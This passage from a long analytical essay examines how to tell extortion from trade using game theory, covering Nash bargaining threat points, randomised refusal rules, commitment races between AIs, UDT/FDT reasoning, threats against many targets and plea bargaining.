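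Suppose a clean flat is worth 10 points a week to each of them, and the effort of cleaning it subtracts 6. Under the old arrangement, Carol gets 4 points and Dan gets 10. If they share the work, each gets 7. With the old arrangement as the baseline, Dan loses 3 points by yielding, so the loss condition holds. If Carol would not issue an ultimatum that she knew Dan would reject, the dependence condition holds too. The test then classifies Carol as an extortionist and implies that Dan would gain by being known to refuse.

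One commenter offered the case as a counterexample to a similar definition of extortion. The person who proposed that definition was nearly persuaded, but replied that being known to refuse might not help Dan. Carol might move out, evict him, or stop cleaning anyway because she prefers a messy but fair household. She gets 4 points a week from cleaning for both of them, and would also get 4 living alone if her new flat needed as much work, so a little resentment would be enough to make her move out. Dan would then have to clean the flat himself and would get 4 points, less than the 7 he gets by sharing. If he thinks Carol would leave a known refuser with probability *q* and otherwise carry on as before, he expects 10 − 6*q* points from a policy of refusing, which beats sharing only if *q* is below one half.

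This is a gap in the two-condition test. The argument for the test assumed that making no offer leaves the target with v(none), but there is more than one way to make no offer. Carol can withhold the ultimatum and keep cleaning, or withhold it and leave. If v(none) means the old arrangement, both conditions can hold even when refusing is a mistake.

### Nash's threat point

Whether Dan should share the cleaning depends on what Carol would do if they failed to agree. In John Nash's 1953 model of bargaining, each player first chooses a threat, an action she must carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the threat point, which is what each player gets without a deal. The players then agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains over the threat point.

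If the players value money in proportion to its amount and can pay each other, each gets her threat-point payoff plus half of whatever the agreement adds. Let S be the total they can share by agreeing, and let *a* and *b* be what Alice and Bob get at the threat point. Alice then ends up with

(S + *a* − *b*) / 2

Alice therefore wants a threat that makes *a* − *b* as large as possible. She will even choose one that hurts her, as long as it hurts Bob more.

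Alice's button costs her $500 to press. If her threat is to do nothing, *a* and *b* are both $10,000, S is $20,000, and nobody pays anything. If her threat is to press the button, *a* is $9,500 and *b* is zero, so Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. If she instead has no button but can fix Bob's roof, which would cost her $500 and be worth $10,000 to him, her threat is to leave the roof alone. S is then $29,500, and each of them ends up with $14,750.

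Alice gains $4,750 in both cases. Only Bob's result differs, and calling $5,250 a loss and $14,750 a gain means comparing them with the $10,000 he started with. In Nash's model that starting point has no special standing, because doing nothing is one of the threats Alice could have chosen.

Some cases fall between the button and the roof. Suppose Alice covered Bob's leaking roof with her own tarpaulin last winter and now says she will take it away unless he pays. If he pays, Bob is worse off than he was yesterday but better off than if she had never helped. A company that is a supplier's only possible customer is in a position similar to Alice's. Commenting on *Extortion beats brinksmanship*, Armstrong observes that for such a supplier "I won't buy from you" amounts to "I will ruin you", even though refusing to buy is the ordinary way to end a negotiation.

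Oscar Cunningham argued in the discussion under *Duller blackmail definitions* that blackmail and trade are the same problem of dividing a surplus. If a seller values an object at £9 and a buyer values it at £1,000, a sale creates £991 for them to divide. If publishing some letters would harm two people, destroying the letters creates a surplus equal to the harm that each avoids. Cunningham thought the cases feel different because the letters have an obvious division: the holder destroys them and nobody pays. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an outcome people settle on without discussion because it stands out. An agent that always insists on a fair share will then refuse to pay the blackmailer, but only because it has a view about what is fair.

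Nash's model assumes that both players can bind themselves to their threats, and that both accept the threat point as the place to start dividing. Bob can't become known beforehand as someone who ignores the button. The model therefore shows how much a threat is worth against people who bargain this way, but it doesn't show that refusing threats is irrational.

### Extortion by promising payments

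An extortionist can work entirely with rewards, so the use of harm is not a reliable way to identify extortion. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes an outsider who demands a fee from one player and promises a payment if she declines. In the paper's first example, two players each choose a move without seeing the other's. The table gives her payoff and then his, in euros.

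| | He plays Left | He plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| She plays Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| She plays Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

She does better with Bottom whatever the other player does, and he does better with Right whatever she does, so each gets €10. The outsider now asks her for €2. If she declines, the outsider is bound to give the other player €3 for choosing Left. The other player would then choose Left, which would bring him €11 instead of €10, and she would get only €6. Paying the fee leaves her with €8, so she pays. The outsider could have charged her anything below €4 and could have promised the other player anything above €2. As long as she pays the fee, the outsider never has to make the promised payment.

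In a variant, the outsider promises the money to the woman he is extorting. The payoffs are the same except that, if she plays Top, the other player now gets €6 from Left and €4 from Right. The outsider demands €2 and says that if she refuses, he will give her €3 whenever she plays Top. With that payment, Top is worth €1 more to her than Bottom whatever the other player does. The other player foresees that she will play Top and switches to Left, which leaves her with €7. She therefore pays the outsider €2 so that he won't give her the €3. *Game Manipulators* (2023) has a similar scheme with a fee of €3 and a promised payment of €2.

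Ramírez and colleagues show that the outsider can profit whenever the promised payment would move the game to an equilibrium that is worse for the player he is extorting. An equilibrium here is a pair of moves where neither player would gain by changing only their own, and they consider only games that have exactly one. Among two-player games with two moves each, classified by how each player ranks the outcomes, the first scheme works in the 56.25 per cent where at least one player gets her best possible result in equilibrium. Games that give both players their best result are the most exposed, since the outsider can extort either of them. The scheme in which the target would also receive the payment works in only 16.67 per cent.

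The two-condition test catches both schemes. In the original game v(none) is €10, v(yield) is €8 and v(refuse) is €6, so the loss condition holds. The dependence condition also holds, because the outsider would lose €3 if she refused and so would not make the demand if he knew she would refuse. Ramírez and colleagues assume that she decides only after he has bound himself, when paying is the better choice. If she were known to refuse, she would keep her €10. Refusing leaves her better off on average even against an outsider who often misjudges people, provided he mistakes refusers for payers less than half the time.

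In the variant, she can do even better if the other player knows that she will play Bottom despite the promised payment. He then has no reason to leave Right, so she gets €10 even after declining, and the outsider pays nothing. The scheme therefore works only on someone whom others expect to take the money.

When the other player runs this second scheme himself, he risks more. If she pays, he ends up with €12 instead of €10. If she declines and takes his €3, the game moves to an equilibrium that leaves him with €3. He gains €2 or loses €7, so he needs to be more than 78 per cent sure she will pay.

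The baseline is easy to identify here because the outsider arrives at a finished game and gains nothing from the payment he promises. It would be harder to identify if he sold something people need in order to play Left. He might then pay the other player to choose Left whether or not she was open to extortion, and paying him to stop would be a trade, like paying a neighbour who loves loud music to turn it down. The test distinguishes these cases by the outsider's reasons, and offering rewards does not count in his favour.

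### Whether a comparison of policies needs a default

Defenders of the test reply that it never needed a moral default. A commenter under *Extortion and trade negotiations* wanted to replace defaults with facts about what others expect. Armstrong thought that "counterfactual" was just another word for "default", meaning what would have happened if the offerer had not decided to extort or trade. The commenter answered that this was the wrong counterfactual, because the target needs to know what would happen if it behaved differently, or if others believed that it would. The commenter added that talk of defaults draws attention to norms, which are the wrong place to start.

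We can write this without v(none). Let w(yield) be how well the target does overall if others know that it would yield, and w(refuse) how well it does if they know that it would refuse. Each includes whatever the offerer would do on learning the target's policy. Refusing is the better policy when

w(refuse) > w(yield)

This resolves the chores case. If Carol would leave a known refuser, w(refuse) is 4 and w(yield) is 7, so Dan should share the work, and nobody has to decide whether the old arrangement was the proper one. It also explains how an opponent differs from a landslide, which does not respond to anyone's policy. In the baron's case, it implies that the comparison has to start with his trip to the shop, because he went there on a prediction about the countess. Starting there, she does better as a known refuser.

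The semi-open thread has a case designed to make the default unclear. A manufacturer agrees to build a car for £100. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, so the customer, who much prefers black, assumes the car will be black, and the contract doesn't mention the colour. The manufacturer then commits to painting it green unless the customer pays another £10. We could argue about what the contract implied, but one commenter said that the manufacturer would not make this threat to a customer who ignored such threats, and would have no motive to use green paint if the customer were a rock.

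Someone replied in the same thread that defining the rock is like defining the default. The rock might be a machine that offers £10 whenever green paint is mentioned. A defender can say that such a machine is a payer, whatever it is made of, because what matters is how it responds to the demand. But the objection does show that the formula doesn't specify how much the imagined refuser refuses. Dan could refuse to clean under an ultimatum, refuse ever to clean, or refuse to do more than a third, and Carol might respond differently to each. The target therefore has to compare many policies, not just "yield" and "refuse".

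The comparison also depends on facts about the offerer that may be hard to establish. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed asking what the passer-by would do if he thought that nobody responded to incentives. A decent person would save the drowning child anyway, so his demand for $1,000 is blackmail, while someone who cared nothing for children would let him drown, so the same demand is a trade. The commenter noticed that this gives people a reason to make themselves cruel so that their threats look like offers. People can also pretend that the harm would happen anyway. Armstrong describes negotiators who say that they bear no ill will but cannot control their army or their president, and that they want help in preventing the harm.

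Sometimes no individual's choice depends on the target. Armstrong imagines photographers who happen to catch adulterous couples in their pictures and charge to suppress them. None of them goes looking for couples, but those who work where lovers meet earn enough to stay in business, and the others change jobs. One couple's refusal to pay doesn't change where a photographer stands. If all couples refused, these photographers would gradually disappear. Whether refusal prevents the demand therefore depends on whether we consider one couple's policy or everyone's.

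The comparison does worst at separating extortion from trade, which is what the test was meant to do. Armstrong imagines someone who owns a bauble that can save a civilisation from destruction and commits to selling it for no less than 99.9 per cent of the civilisation's value. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this is a problem of dividing the gains from trade, not blackmail. Suppose a fair price would be 50 per cent. If the buyers convincingly commit to paying no more than 10 per cent, a seller who follows CDT will accept, since 10 per cent is better than nothing. The buyers then keep 90 per cent instead of 50. If they compare policies, they should therefore refuse even the fair price, just as Bob should refuse Alice.

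A defender can still separate extortion from trade by asking whether the buyers would be better off if the seller did not exist. Without the bauble they would all die, so the sale is a trade at any price below the full value. But this test depends on a baseline again, and it gives the buyers no reason to reject a price of 99.9 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that a rational agent should probably hold out for something very close to the fair division. He acknowledged that nobody had worked out in general what the fair division is, and left open whether a completed theory would treat unfair prices and blackmail as the same problem. Armstrong had seen no theory that drew the line between extortion and trade, and asked where it would fall in a case where two agents could each have built, or not built, objects that help or harm the other.

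## Offerers who commit to threaten whatever the target does

A policy of refusing protects Bob only because Alice takes it into account. If she knows he will refuse, she leaves him alone. But she could commit to threatening him whatever his policy is, and then the policy would no longer deter her.

### How the regress runs

Suppose Alice builds a machine that will demand $1,000 from Bob tomorrow and destroy his $10,000 if he doesn't pay. As with the button, destroying his money would cost her $500. She builds the machine without finding out whether Bob would pay, and she cannot switch it off. The demand will reach him whatever his policy is, so O(yield) and O(refuse) are both 1. The dependence condition fails, so the demand is not extortion under the two-condition test. If Bob refuses only demands that are extortion under that test, he pays, because paying leaves him with $9,000 and refusing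 leaves him with nothing.

Alice gains $1,000, and she built the machine because she expected Bob to reason this way. He therefore has a motive to widen his policy and refuse anyone who made her threat independent of what he does so that he would pay. If Alice foresees this, she won't build the machine, since it would cost her $500 and bring in nothing. In effect, Bob now applies the dependence condition to Alice's earlier decision to build the machine instead of to her demand.

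Alice can likewise decide to build the machine without considering how Bob treats people who build machines. If he extends his policy to cover people who decide that way, she can ignore that too. However long they go on, each is choosing between a policy that responds to the other's and one that doesn't.

| | Bob pays only if Alice is immovable | Bob refuses every threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens only if she expects Bob to pay | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 |
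| Alice is immovable, and threatens whatever Bob does | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |

If neither gives way, Alice loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000, the worst result for both. Alice does best to be immovable if Bob will pay, and to respond to his policy if he won't. Once her policy is fixed, Bob never does better by refusing every threat than by paying only when she is immovable. The two policies do equally well if she responds to him, but refusing leaves him $9,000 worse off if she is immovable. His only reason to refuse every threat is that this may persuade Alice not to become immovable, which can happen only if she looks at his policy before settling on hers.

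*Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* classifies blackmail as a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In its example, if the target gives in, the target loses 2 points and the blackmailer gains 1. If the target holds out, both lose 10. Whoever commits first wins against a rational opponent. But every rational player knows this, and if both commit, both lose.

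A reader of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) illustrates the regress with HawkBot, an imaginary player who never swerves. Swerving for HawkBot seems right, since a crash is worse. But if others predict that a player will swerve, they will turn themselves into HawkBots. A player who refuses to swerve for HawkBot is in effect another HawkBot, and two HawkBots crash when they meet. The reader concludes that neither choice can be right.

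### Natural boulders and manufactured ones

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* advises targets to ignore how the other party became immovable. If a stone has "Threat" written on it, Samin recommends responding as you would to a person who made the same threat, even though nothing you do will change the stone. A reader objected that a driver will obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards her. She will also swerve for a charging animal too stupid to model her thoughts. But if people swerve for both, others have an incentive to look like boulders or to stop modelling anyone else.

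Samin answered that an agent using UDT or FDT swerves if its readiness to swerve has no connection with the boulder being there, and stays on course if that readiness attracts boulders. Samin later added that such agents swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that someone created to influence them. The second kind includes a person who turned herself into a boulder because she expected some agents to swerve, even if she never thought about this particular driver.

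By this rule, Bob would pay a technician $1,000 to stop a computer fault from wiping out his savings but refuse to pay Alice's machine, even though the sums are the same. He would also avoid crashing into a falling rock. But he could no longer follow the advice to ignore how the other party came to be immovable, because he would have to know where the danger came from.

Bob may have to look back a long way. Suppose Alice hires a debt collector who has no authority to negotiate and will press the button if Bob doesn't pay, whatever he says. One participant in the discussion suggested asking who benefits if the target gives in. If an agent sends a minion, or acts like a rock for one encounter and then collects the money, the target should reason about that agent, not the minion or the act. Another participant compared this to customer service departments, whose staff may be employed to send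 complainants away with nothing and never refer them to a manager. Bob should therefore base his decision on why Alice hired the collector.

The test is harder to apply when Alice changes her own preferences. Suppose she takes a drug that makes her enjoy pressing the button as much as she would enjoy $700. Pressing it now leaves her $200 better off, so she would press it even if she knew that Bob would refuse, just as a lender would repossess a valuable house. Her present preferences make the demand look like a promise to act in her own interest. But under Samin's condition, nobody may have shaped those preferences to make targets pay, so Bob should consider the preferences Alice had before she took the drug, when pressing the button would have cost her $500.

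A threat can arise without anyone planning it. Suppose some people are born with a taste for destroying other people's savings. They grow rich in places where victims pay them not to, and their children copy them. They all sincerely enjoy the destruction, and none of them acquired the taste to influence anyone. If we ask whether someone created the threat on purpose, these people are like a natural hazard, such as a falling boulder, and Bob should pay them. If we ask whether giving in leads to more such threats, he should refuse, because the payments caused the taste to spread.

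The question about bringing more boulders fits the purpose of the test better, since it is about what refusal would prevent. It also suggests that Bob need only look back to the earliest choice or process that would have gone differently if he, or people who reason as he does, had a different policy. But Bob's own refusal may have had almost no effect on a habit that spread over generations, and any target who is one among many faces the same difficulty.

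Alice will also try to make the history look natural. Samin considers what to do if some agents can turn into animals and nobody can tell which charging animals used to be agents. Samin proposes swerving most of the time but sometimes, at random, shooting the animal with a tranquilliser gun. A target who cannot tell a natural danger from an artificial one can thus reduce the reward for disguise without resisting every time.

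### Giving in too rarely to reward the threat

Samin's main proposal is also to respond at random, in this case to threats that the target recognises. Let *g* be what the offerer gains if the target gives in, and *c* what she loses if the target refuses and she carries out the threat. Both are measured against what she would get without making the threat. If the target gives in with probability *p*, the threat brings her *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, so it loses her money when

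*p* < *c* / (*g* + *c*)

| Case | *g* | *c* | Give in with a probability just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposer offers $4 out of $10 | $1 | $5 | 5/6, or 83.3 per cent |
| A driver commits to holding course | 3 points | 102 points | 102/105, or 97.1 per cent |
| Alice threatens to press her button | $1,000 | $500 | 1/3, or 33.3 per cent |
| A blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 by publishing | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent |

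Compared with the $5 she would get from an even split, the proposer gains $1 if the other player accepts her offer and loses $5 if he refuses. Samin takes this part of the rule from Yudkowsky, who adds that the acceptance rate should fall further below the threshold as offers become more unfair, so that the proposer loses a little more with each step away from an even split.

In Chicken, a driver earns 5 points by holding course while the other swerves, the one who swerves loses 1, and each loses 100 if they crash. The fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each driver an average of 2 points. A driver committed to holding course averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 points against an opponent who swerves 97 per cent of the time, slightly less than she would get from the coin toss. If he swerved 98 per cent of the time, she would average 2.9 and do better by committing.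 Her opponent averages −3.97 points when he swerves 97 per cent of the time, compared with −100 if he never swerves.

The rule works less well for Bob. If Alice does threaten him and he pays just under a third of the time, he ends up with an average of about $3,000 of his original $10,000, though refusing every time would leave him with nothing. The rule is most useful when carrying out the threat would badly hurt the person who made it. In the mechanical blackmail case, the blackmailer stands to lose as much as her target, so the target can pay nearly every time and lose only about $2,000 on average. The less the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, the closer the rule comes to never paying.

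One reader proposed a simpler rule for dividing the $10, which is to accept any fraction of the money with a probability equal to that fraction. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer. But a player who follows it accepts $4 only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent under Samin's rule, and rejects half of all even splits.

To use the rule, a target must know what the offerer gains from a successful threat, what she loses by carrying it out, and what she would have had without threatening. If pressing the button cost Alice only $50, the rule would require Bob to pay less than one time in 21. If he went on paying a third of the time because he believed it cost her $500, she would make $300 on average from each threat. An offerer facing a target who follows the rule gains by exaggerating how much carrying out her threat would hurt her. For a target who knows only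 a little about the offerer's payoffs and does not refuse outright, Samin advises giving in only at a rate the target is certain will not reward the threat.

The figures also depend on Alice carrying out her threat whenever Bob refuses. If she can back down without losing anything, *c* is zero, and any chance of payment makes the threat worth trying. The rule deters only an offerer who knows about it. Someone in the discussion suggested that people could publish statistics on how they had responded to similar threats.

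Bargaining in several rounds creates another loophole. An offerer can start with a terrible offer and improve it slightly after each refusal, giving the target many chances to accept something unfair. The target might respond by refusing all unfair offers after the first. But as someone pointed out, the offerer can then propose to keep $9, which the target accepts about half the time, and offer an even split if she refuses. The offerer averages $7. The suggested remedy is to reject every opening offer, explain the rule, and decide by chance only when an offer is truly final. A critic answered that people sometimes return with a better offer for honest reasons, such as learning that their alternative is worse than they expected. If the target can't tell these people from those exploiting the rule, she must either lose some good trades or let some people exploit her.

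In bargaining, the rule also needs a fair division to measure offers against. If the proposer sincerely thinks $4 is fair and the responder thinks $5 is, they fail to agree one time in six and lose $1.67 on average. A reader worried that in complicated negotiations such disagreements could lead to losses almost as large as those from never giving in, unless people revise their ideas of fairness after repeated rejections. Samin thought that children learning to play together should do this, but that adults facing strangers probably should not.

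### Commitment races

An offerer who commits early enough may never learn that her target follows Samin's rule. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) considers what happens when many agents see the advantage of committing early. Kokotajlo assumes that they choose actions only by their expected consequences and do not care whether someone else's malice created their situation. Such agents threaten anyone who might give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they fear for their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit before the others.

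An agent commits "before" the others, and so is ahead in the race, if it settles its policy before it has learned or worked out what they have settled on, regardless of who decides first in time. Merely thinking about an opponent can put it behind, because it may realise that the opponent will not back down. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes the race more intense, since many others may be predicting an agent's thoughts and the agent cannot bluff. Rival simulators who want to influence the same AI could end up in such a race.

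Agents in a race have a motive to commit while they still know very little, and their commitments may clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Many years later the AIs meet, and because their ideas of a reasonable request differ slightly, their commitments force them into a war, even though neither set out to extort anything.

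This can happen even if neither party is hasty. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent disastrous conflicts between powerful AIs, gives an example in *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either discovers the conflict.

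Soto argues that UDT doesn't remove the need for haste, even though it lets an agent follow the policy that its earlier self would have chosen. Consider a driver who waits to see whether her opponent is aggressive, and is aggressive only if the opponent isn't. She never crashes, but anyone who predicts her policy will be aggressive and win. Letting her choice depend on what the opponent does helps her respond well, but it also gives the opponent a way to control her. She can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding which facts to act on, because that decision would itself depend on what she had learned.

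Yudkowsky replied that UDT has never required an agent to avoid information. A UDT agent responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so news can hurt it only if some perverse agent punishes it for knowing, and that agent must lose by doing so. Soto agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes, but said the problem is whether its actions should depend on what it learns. Under UDT, the answer depends on the agent's initial beliefs, which may differ between agents. Two UDT agents who each start out confident that the other will back down can both commit to aggression.

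Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) makes the same point using the game of Chicken in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. If neither agent lets its demand depend on the other's, they are back to moving simultaneously, and each has a reason to hold course if it expects the other to swerve.

### Whether anything favours the target

A critic commenting on Samin's essay concluded that a target and a threatener face the same problem. A target gains from a policy of refusing whatever the threatener does, if the threatener will respond by making no threat. In the same way, a threatener gains from a policy of threatening whatever the target does, if the target will respond by paying. The argument for refusing therefore also supports threatening people whatever they do.

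DiGiovanni examines the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This prevents conflict if nearly every capable agent follows it. But two agents can accept the same decision theory and differ in how they model the problem, which evidence they notice and how they approximate ideal reasoning. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and no single method works best against all of them. The advice also succeeds if the other side chooses its best response to it. But the target has deliberately not chosen its own best response to the other side's policy, so it can hardly be certain that the other side will.

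Alice can likewise use Samin's treatment of boulders against Bob, who became a refuser to influence people like her. If he should ignore an immovable threat because someone created it to influence him, she could say that she should ignore his immovable refusal for the same reason. Bob can reasonably answer that without Alice he would still have his $10,000, so his refusal only restores what her threat disturbed. But that answer relies on the baseline again, and Alice is under no pressure to accept it.

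In the discussion of *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, a supporter of Samin's rule expected smart agents to solve the problem without much difficulty. The reply was that, although nobody would rationally threaten a target known to follow the rule, an offerer may have committed herself earlier, when she expected a different policy. Suppose Alice believed that two people in three would pay. Building the machine would then bring her $500 on average, so it was sensible given her beliefs. If she is wrong about Bob, the machine still destroys his savings about two times in three.

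Some differences between targets and threateners might break the tie. The critic under Samin's essay mentions that targets can cooperate with one another. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be unusual, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, and because evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical kinds of fairness. Baumann suggests that a UDT agent might refrain from extortion even when it is sure to be the threatener, because it was originally just as likely to be the target. In the button case, an agent with an even chance of being Alice or Bob would gain nothing on average from a successful threat, which only moves $1,000 from one to the other, and would lose $5,250 on average from a failed one. This gives Alice a reason to refrain only if she uses UDT, starts from that even chance, and thinks that other agents' choices are sufficiently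 linked to hers.

The critic adds that other differences may favour threateners. One such difference in the button example is that a deadlock is twenty times as bad for Bob as for Alice. She gains from being immovable if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that he will pay. Refusing every threat is better for him than always paying only if the chance that she is immovable is below one in ten. Baumann also reports an argument that being worse at prediction can be an advantage. If Bob can predict Alice perfectly and she cannot predict him at all, she can commit herself knowing that he will see it, but he cannot show her a commitment. Bob would have the advantage if their abilities were reversed.

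Greater intelligence would not obviously solve this problem. Soto compares it to Go, where a more intelligent player finds it easier to beat a human but not a copy of itself. As agents get better at coordinating, they also find more ways to get a slightly larger share. DiGiovanni still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects mainly to how confidently others infer this from decision theory.

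Since a deadlock may be impossible to rule out, some proposals are meant to make it less harmful. Yudkowsky suggested that two parties with different ideas of fairness could each make a series of concessions, with every step worse for the party conceding and slightly worse for the other side. A party that considers 100 points each fair might next accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The parties should meet somewhere short of a fight, and neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni replies that a party may refuse to take part if it expects its opponent to back down anyway, because the procedure removes the opponent's fear of a fight and so encourages the opponent to demand more.

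The Center on Long-Term Risk works on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Suppose Bob comes to treat the loss of a worthless token as he treats the loss of his savings, and pays just as often to prevent it. If destroying the token is slightly less bad for Alice than pressing the button, she will threaten to destroy the token instead. When Bob refuses, she destroys it and he keeps his $10,000. This limits the damage when neither gives way, but it doesn't settle who should. It also depends on Bob refusing no more often now that he has only a token to lose, and Alice will want assurance of that before she changes her threat.

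No formal theory yet settles which party should give way. The game in Alice and Bob's table has two equilibria, one in which Alice won't back down and Bob pays, and another in which Bob refuses every threat and Alice leaves him alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* observes that saying the parties might select different equilibria doesn't explain why agents who can make conditional commitments would fail to coordinate. When a reader asked Samin for a version of the theory that would mathematically imply the promised outcomes, someone recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem. Samin would be moderately surprised if UDT or FDT favoured a better policy than the one in the essay, but nobody has worked out either theory in enough detail to check.

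In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could escape a commitment race by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim was that the method can prevent a disaster if both sides do race and their demands overlap slightly.

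## Threats and offers aimed at many targets at once

A threatener can ignore Bob's policy without committing herself to ignore it. If she threatens many people and cannot tell them apart, how any one of them would respond makes almost no difference to her.

Suppose Alice has 100 targets, each with $10,000, and a separate button for each. Pressing a button destroys one person's money and costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from everyone and always carries out her threats. She doesn't know who will pay, but she knows that a fraction *q* of them will. Threatening them is profitable when

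1000*q* > 500(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above one third. If 60 of the 100 pay, she collects $60,000, spends $20,000 punishing the other 40, and keeps $40,000.

### One refuser or all of them

If one of the 60 payers refuses, Alice loses his $1,000 and spends another $500 on his button. She still makes $38,500, so she still threatens everyone, and he loses $10,000 instead of $1,000. Another 26 payers would have to join him before she gave up.

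Whether the dependence condition holds now depends on whose policy we change and what Alice knows. She would skip Bob and save $500 if she learned that he would refuse, but she has no way to learn this. If we change only Bob's policy and she doesn't know, she threatens him anyway, so O(yield) and O(refuse) are both 1 and the threat is not extortion. But if we change every target's policy and she knows it, she would lose $500 on each target, so she threatens nobody and O(refuse) is 0. The loss condition holds as it did when Bob was her only target, so the threat is then extortion.

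The individual version of the test varies one target's policy, while the population version varies everyone's. The population version explains why Alice makes threats at all. The individual version is closer to what Bob needs to know if nobody else's choice is linked to his. With the same demand and damage as before, he should refuse only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that refusing will stop the threats, and a single target among 100 can almost never be that sure.

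### Targets who reason alike

UDT and FDT recommend neither version as it stands. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate why with two people who reason in exactly the same way and choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. An FDT agent cooperates because her twin will reach the same conclusion she does. Bob should likewise consider what would happen if everyone who decides as he does refused, which depends on how many of them there are.

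| | 50 targets, including Bob, decide alike | 10 targets, including Bob, decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| Other targets who pay | 30 | 60 |
| Other targets who refuse | 20 | 30 |
| *q* if Bob's group pays | 80 per cent | 70 per cent |
| *q* if Bob's group refuses | 30 per cent | 60 per cent |
| What Alice would make by threatening everyone if Bob's group refuses | −$5,000 | $40,000 |
| Bob's loss if his group pays | $1,000 | $1,000 |
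| Bob's loss if his group refuses | Nothing | $10,000 |

If 50 like-minded targets refuse, *q* falls below one third and Alice threatens nobody. Bob keeps his $1,000, and so do the 30 people who would have paid. If there are only ten like-minded targets, Alice makes the threats even though they refuse. Refusing then costs Bob $9,000 more than paying, and costs the ten of them $90,000 more in total, so he should pay according to both UDT and FDT.

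Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in *Blackmail, continued*. If everyone used UDT, everyone would refuse and nobody would make the threats. But most people don't use UDT, so even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in. The discussion gives the example of ten UDT agents who are still vulnerable because they are among 1,000 CDT agents. With Alice's figures, it would take more than 2,000 refusers to protect a population that included 1,000 people certain to pay.

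Bob may have little idea how many people decide as he does. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the link between two reasoners weakens but doesn't vanish when one is an imperfect copy of the other. However, nobody has a general method for working out such links. If Bob is unsure, the 90 per cent threshold applies again, this time to the chance that his whole group's refusal would stop the threats.

The targets could also make an agreement instead of relying on similarity. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that they reward whoever would lose least by refusing, and another proposed a mutual fund. In the original example with 60 payers, the fund would have to persuade 27 of them to refuse. It could promise each of them $9,000, or $243,000 in total, and would pay nothing if Alice believed the promise and gave up. The difficulty is that the fund benefits even people who don't contribute.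 Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion in general as a public good of this kind.

Refusal can also work slowly, by reducing the number of threateners. In *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, a fable about evolution, agents meet in random pairs and each names a number. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each agent scores the number it named. Otherwise, both score nothing. Higher scorers leave more descendants. Agents using CDT name 5 when they meet each other, but 1 when they meet a "9-bot", which always names 9. The 9-bots multiply until only a fifth of the population uses CDT.

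Each time an agent refuses to name 1 against a 9-bot, the agent loses one point and the 9-bot loses nine. The 9-bot will never change its number in response. A commenter calculated that a large enough group of refusers would gain on the 9-bots faster by refusing than by giving in. The commenter also thought that CDT agents would refuse too if they cared about their share of the population, so the example may not favour FDT.

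### Prosecutors and plea bargains

Armstrong's main example of a threat against a group is plea bargaining in the United States. Prosecutors threaten defendants with a long list of charges to get them to plead guilty to a lesser one. To keep the threat believable, prosecutors occasionally have to put someone who refuses on trial and seek a severe sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that he will refuse may just make himself the one they choose.

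Some commenters replied that even a small number of refusers would be safe if they could prove they were refusers. Others pointed out that other defendants must also know that the prosecutor can recognise a true refuser, or they will start refusing too when they see one let off. One participant doubted that signals would matter at all, because a typical prosecutor behaves like a short computer script that seeks a reasonable sentence after a guilty plea and the maximum otherwise. Someone replied that prosecutors follow the script because it works. But a small minority of refusers would not stop it from working, unless trials were a heavy burden on the prosecutor.

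In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010) argue that prosecutors have the resources for very few trials. A prosecutor who threatens 100 defendants cannot try them all, whereas Alice can press all 100 buttons if she has to. The paper compares the defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing an opponent with a single bullet. If the soldiers all charged, they would win and lose at most one man, but each would rather someone else went first.

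Suppose a prosecutor has 100 defendants but can hold only one trial, which would lead to ten years in prison. She offers each defendant three years for a guilty plea. If they all refused, one would get ten years and the rest would go free, an average of about five weeks each. The prosecutor can prevent this by publishing the order in which she will choose whom to try among those who refuse. The first defendant on the list knows that he will be tried if he refuses, so he pleads guilty. The trial is then still available for the second defendant, who pleads guilty for the same reason, and so on down the list.

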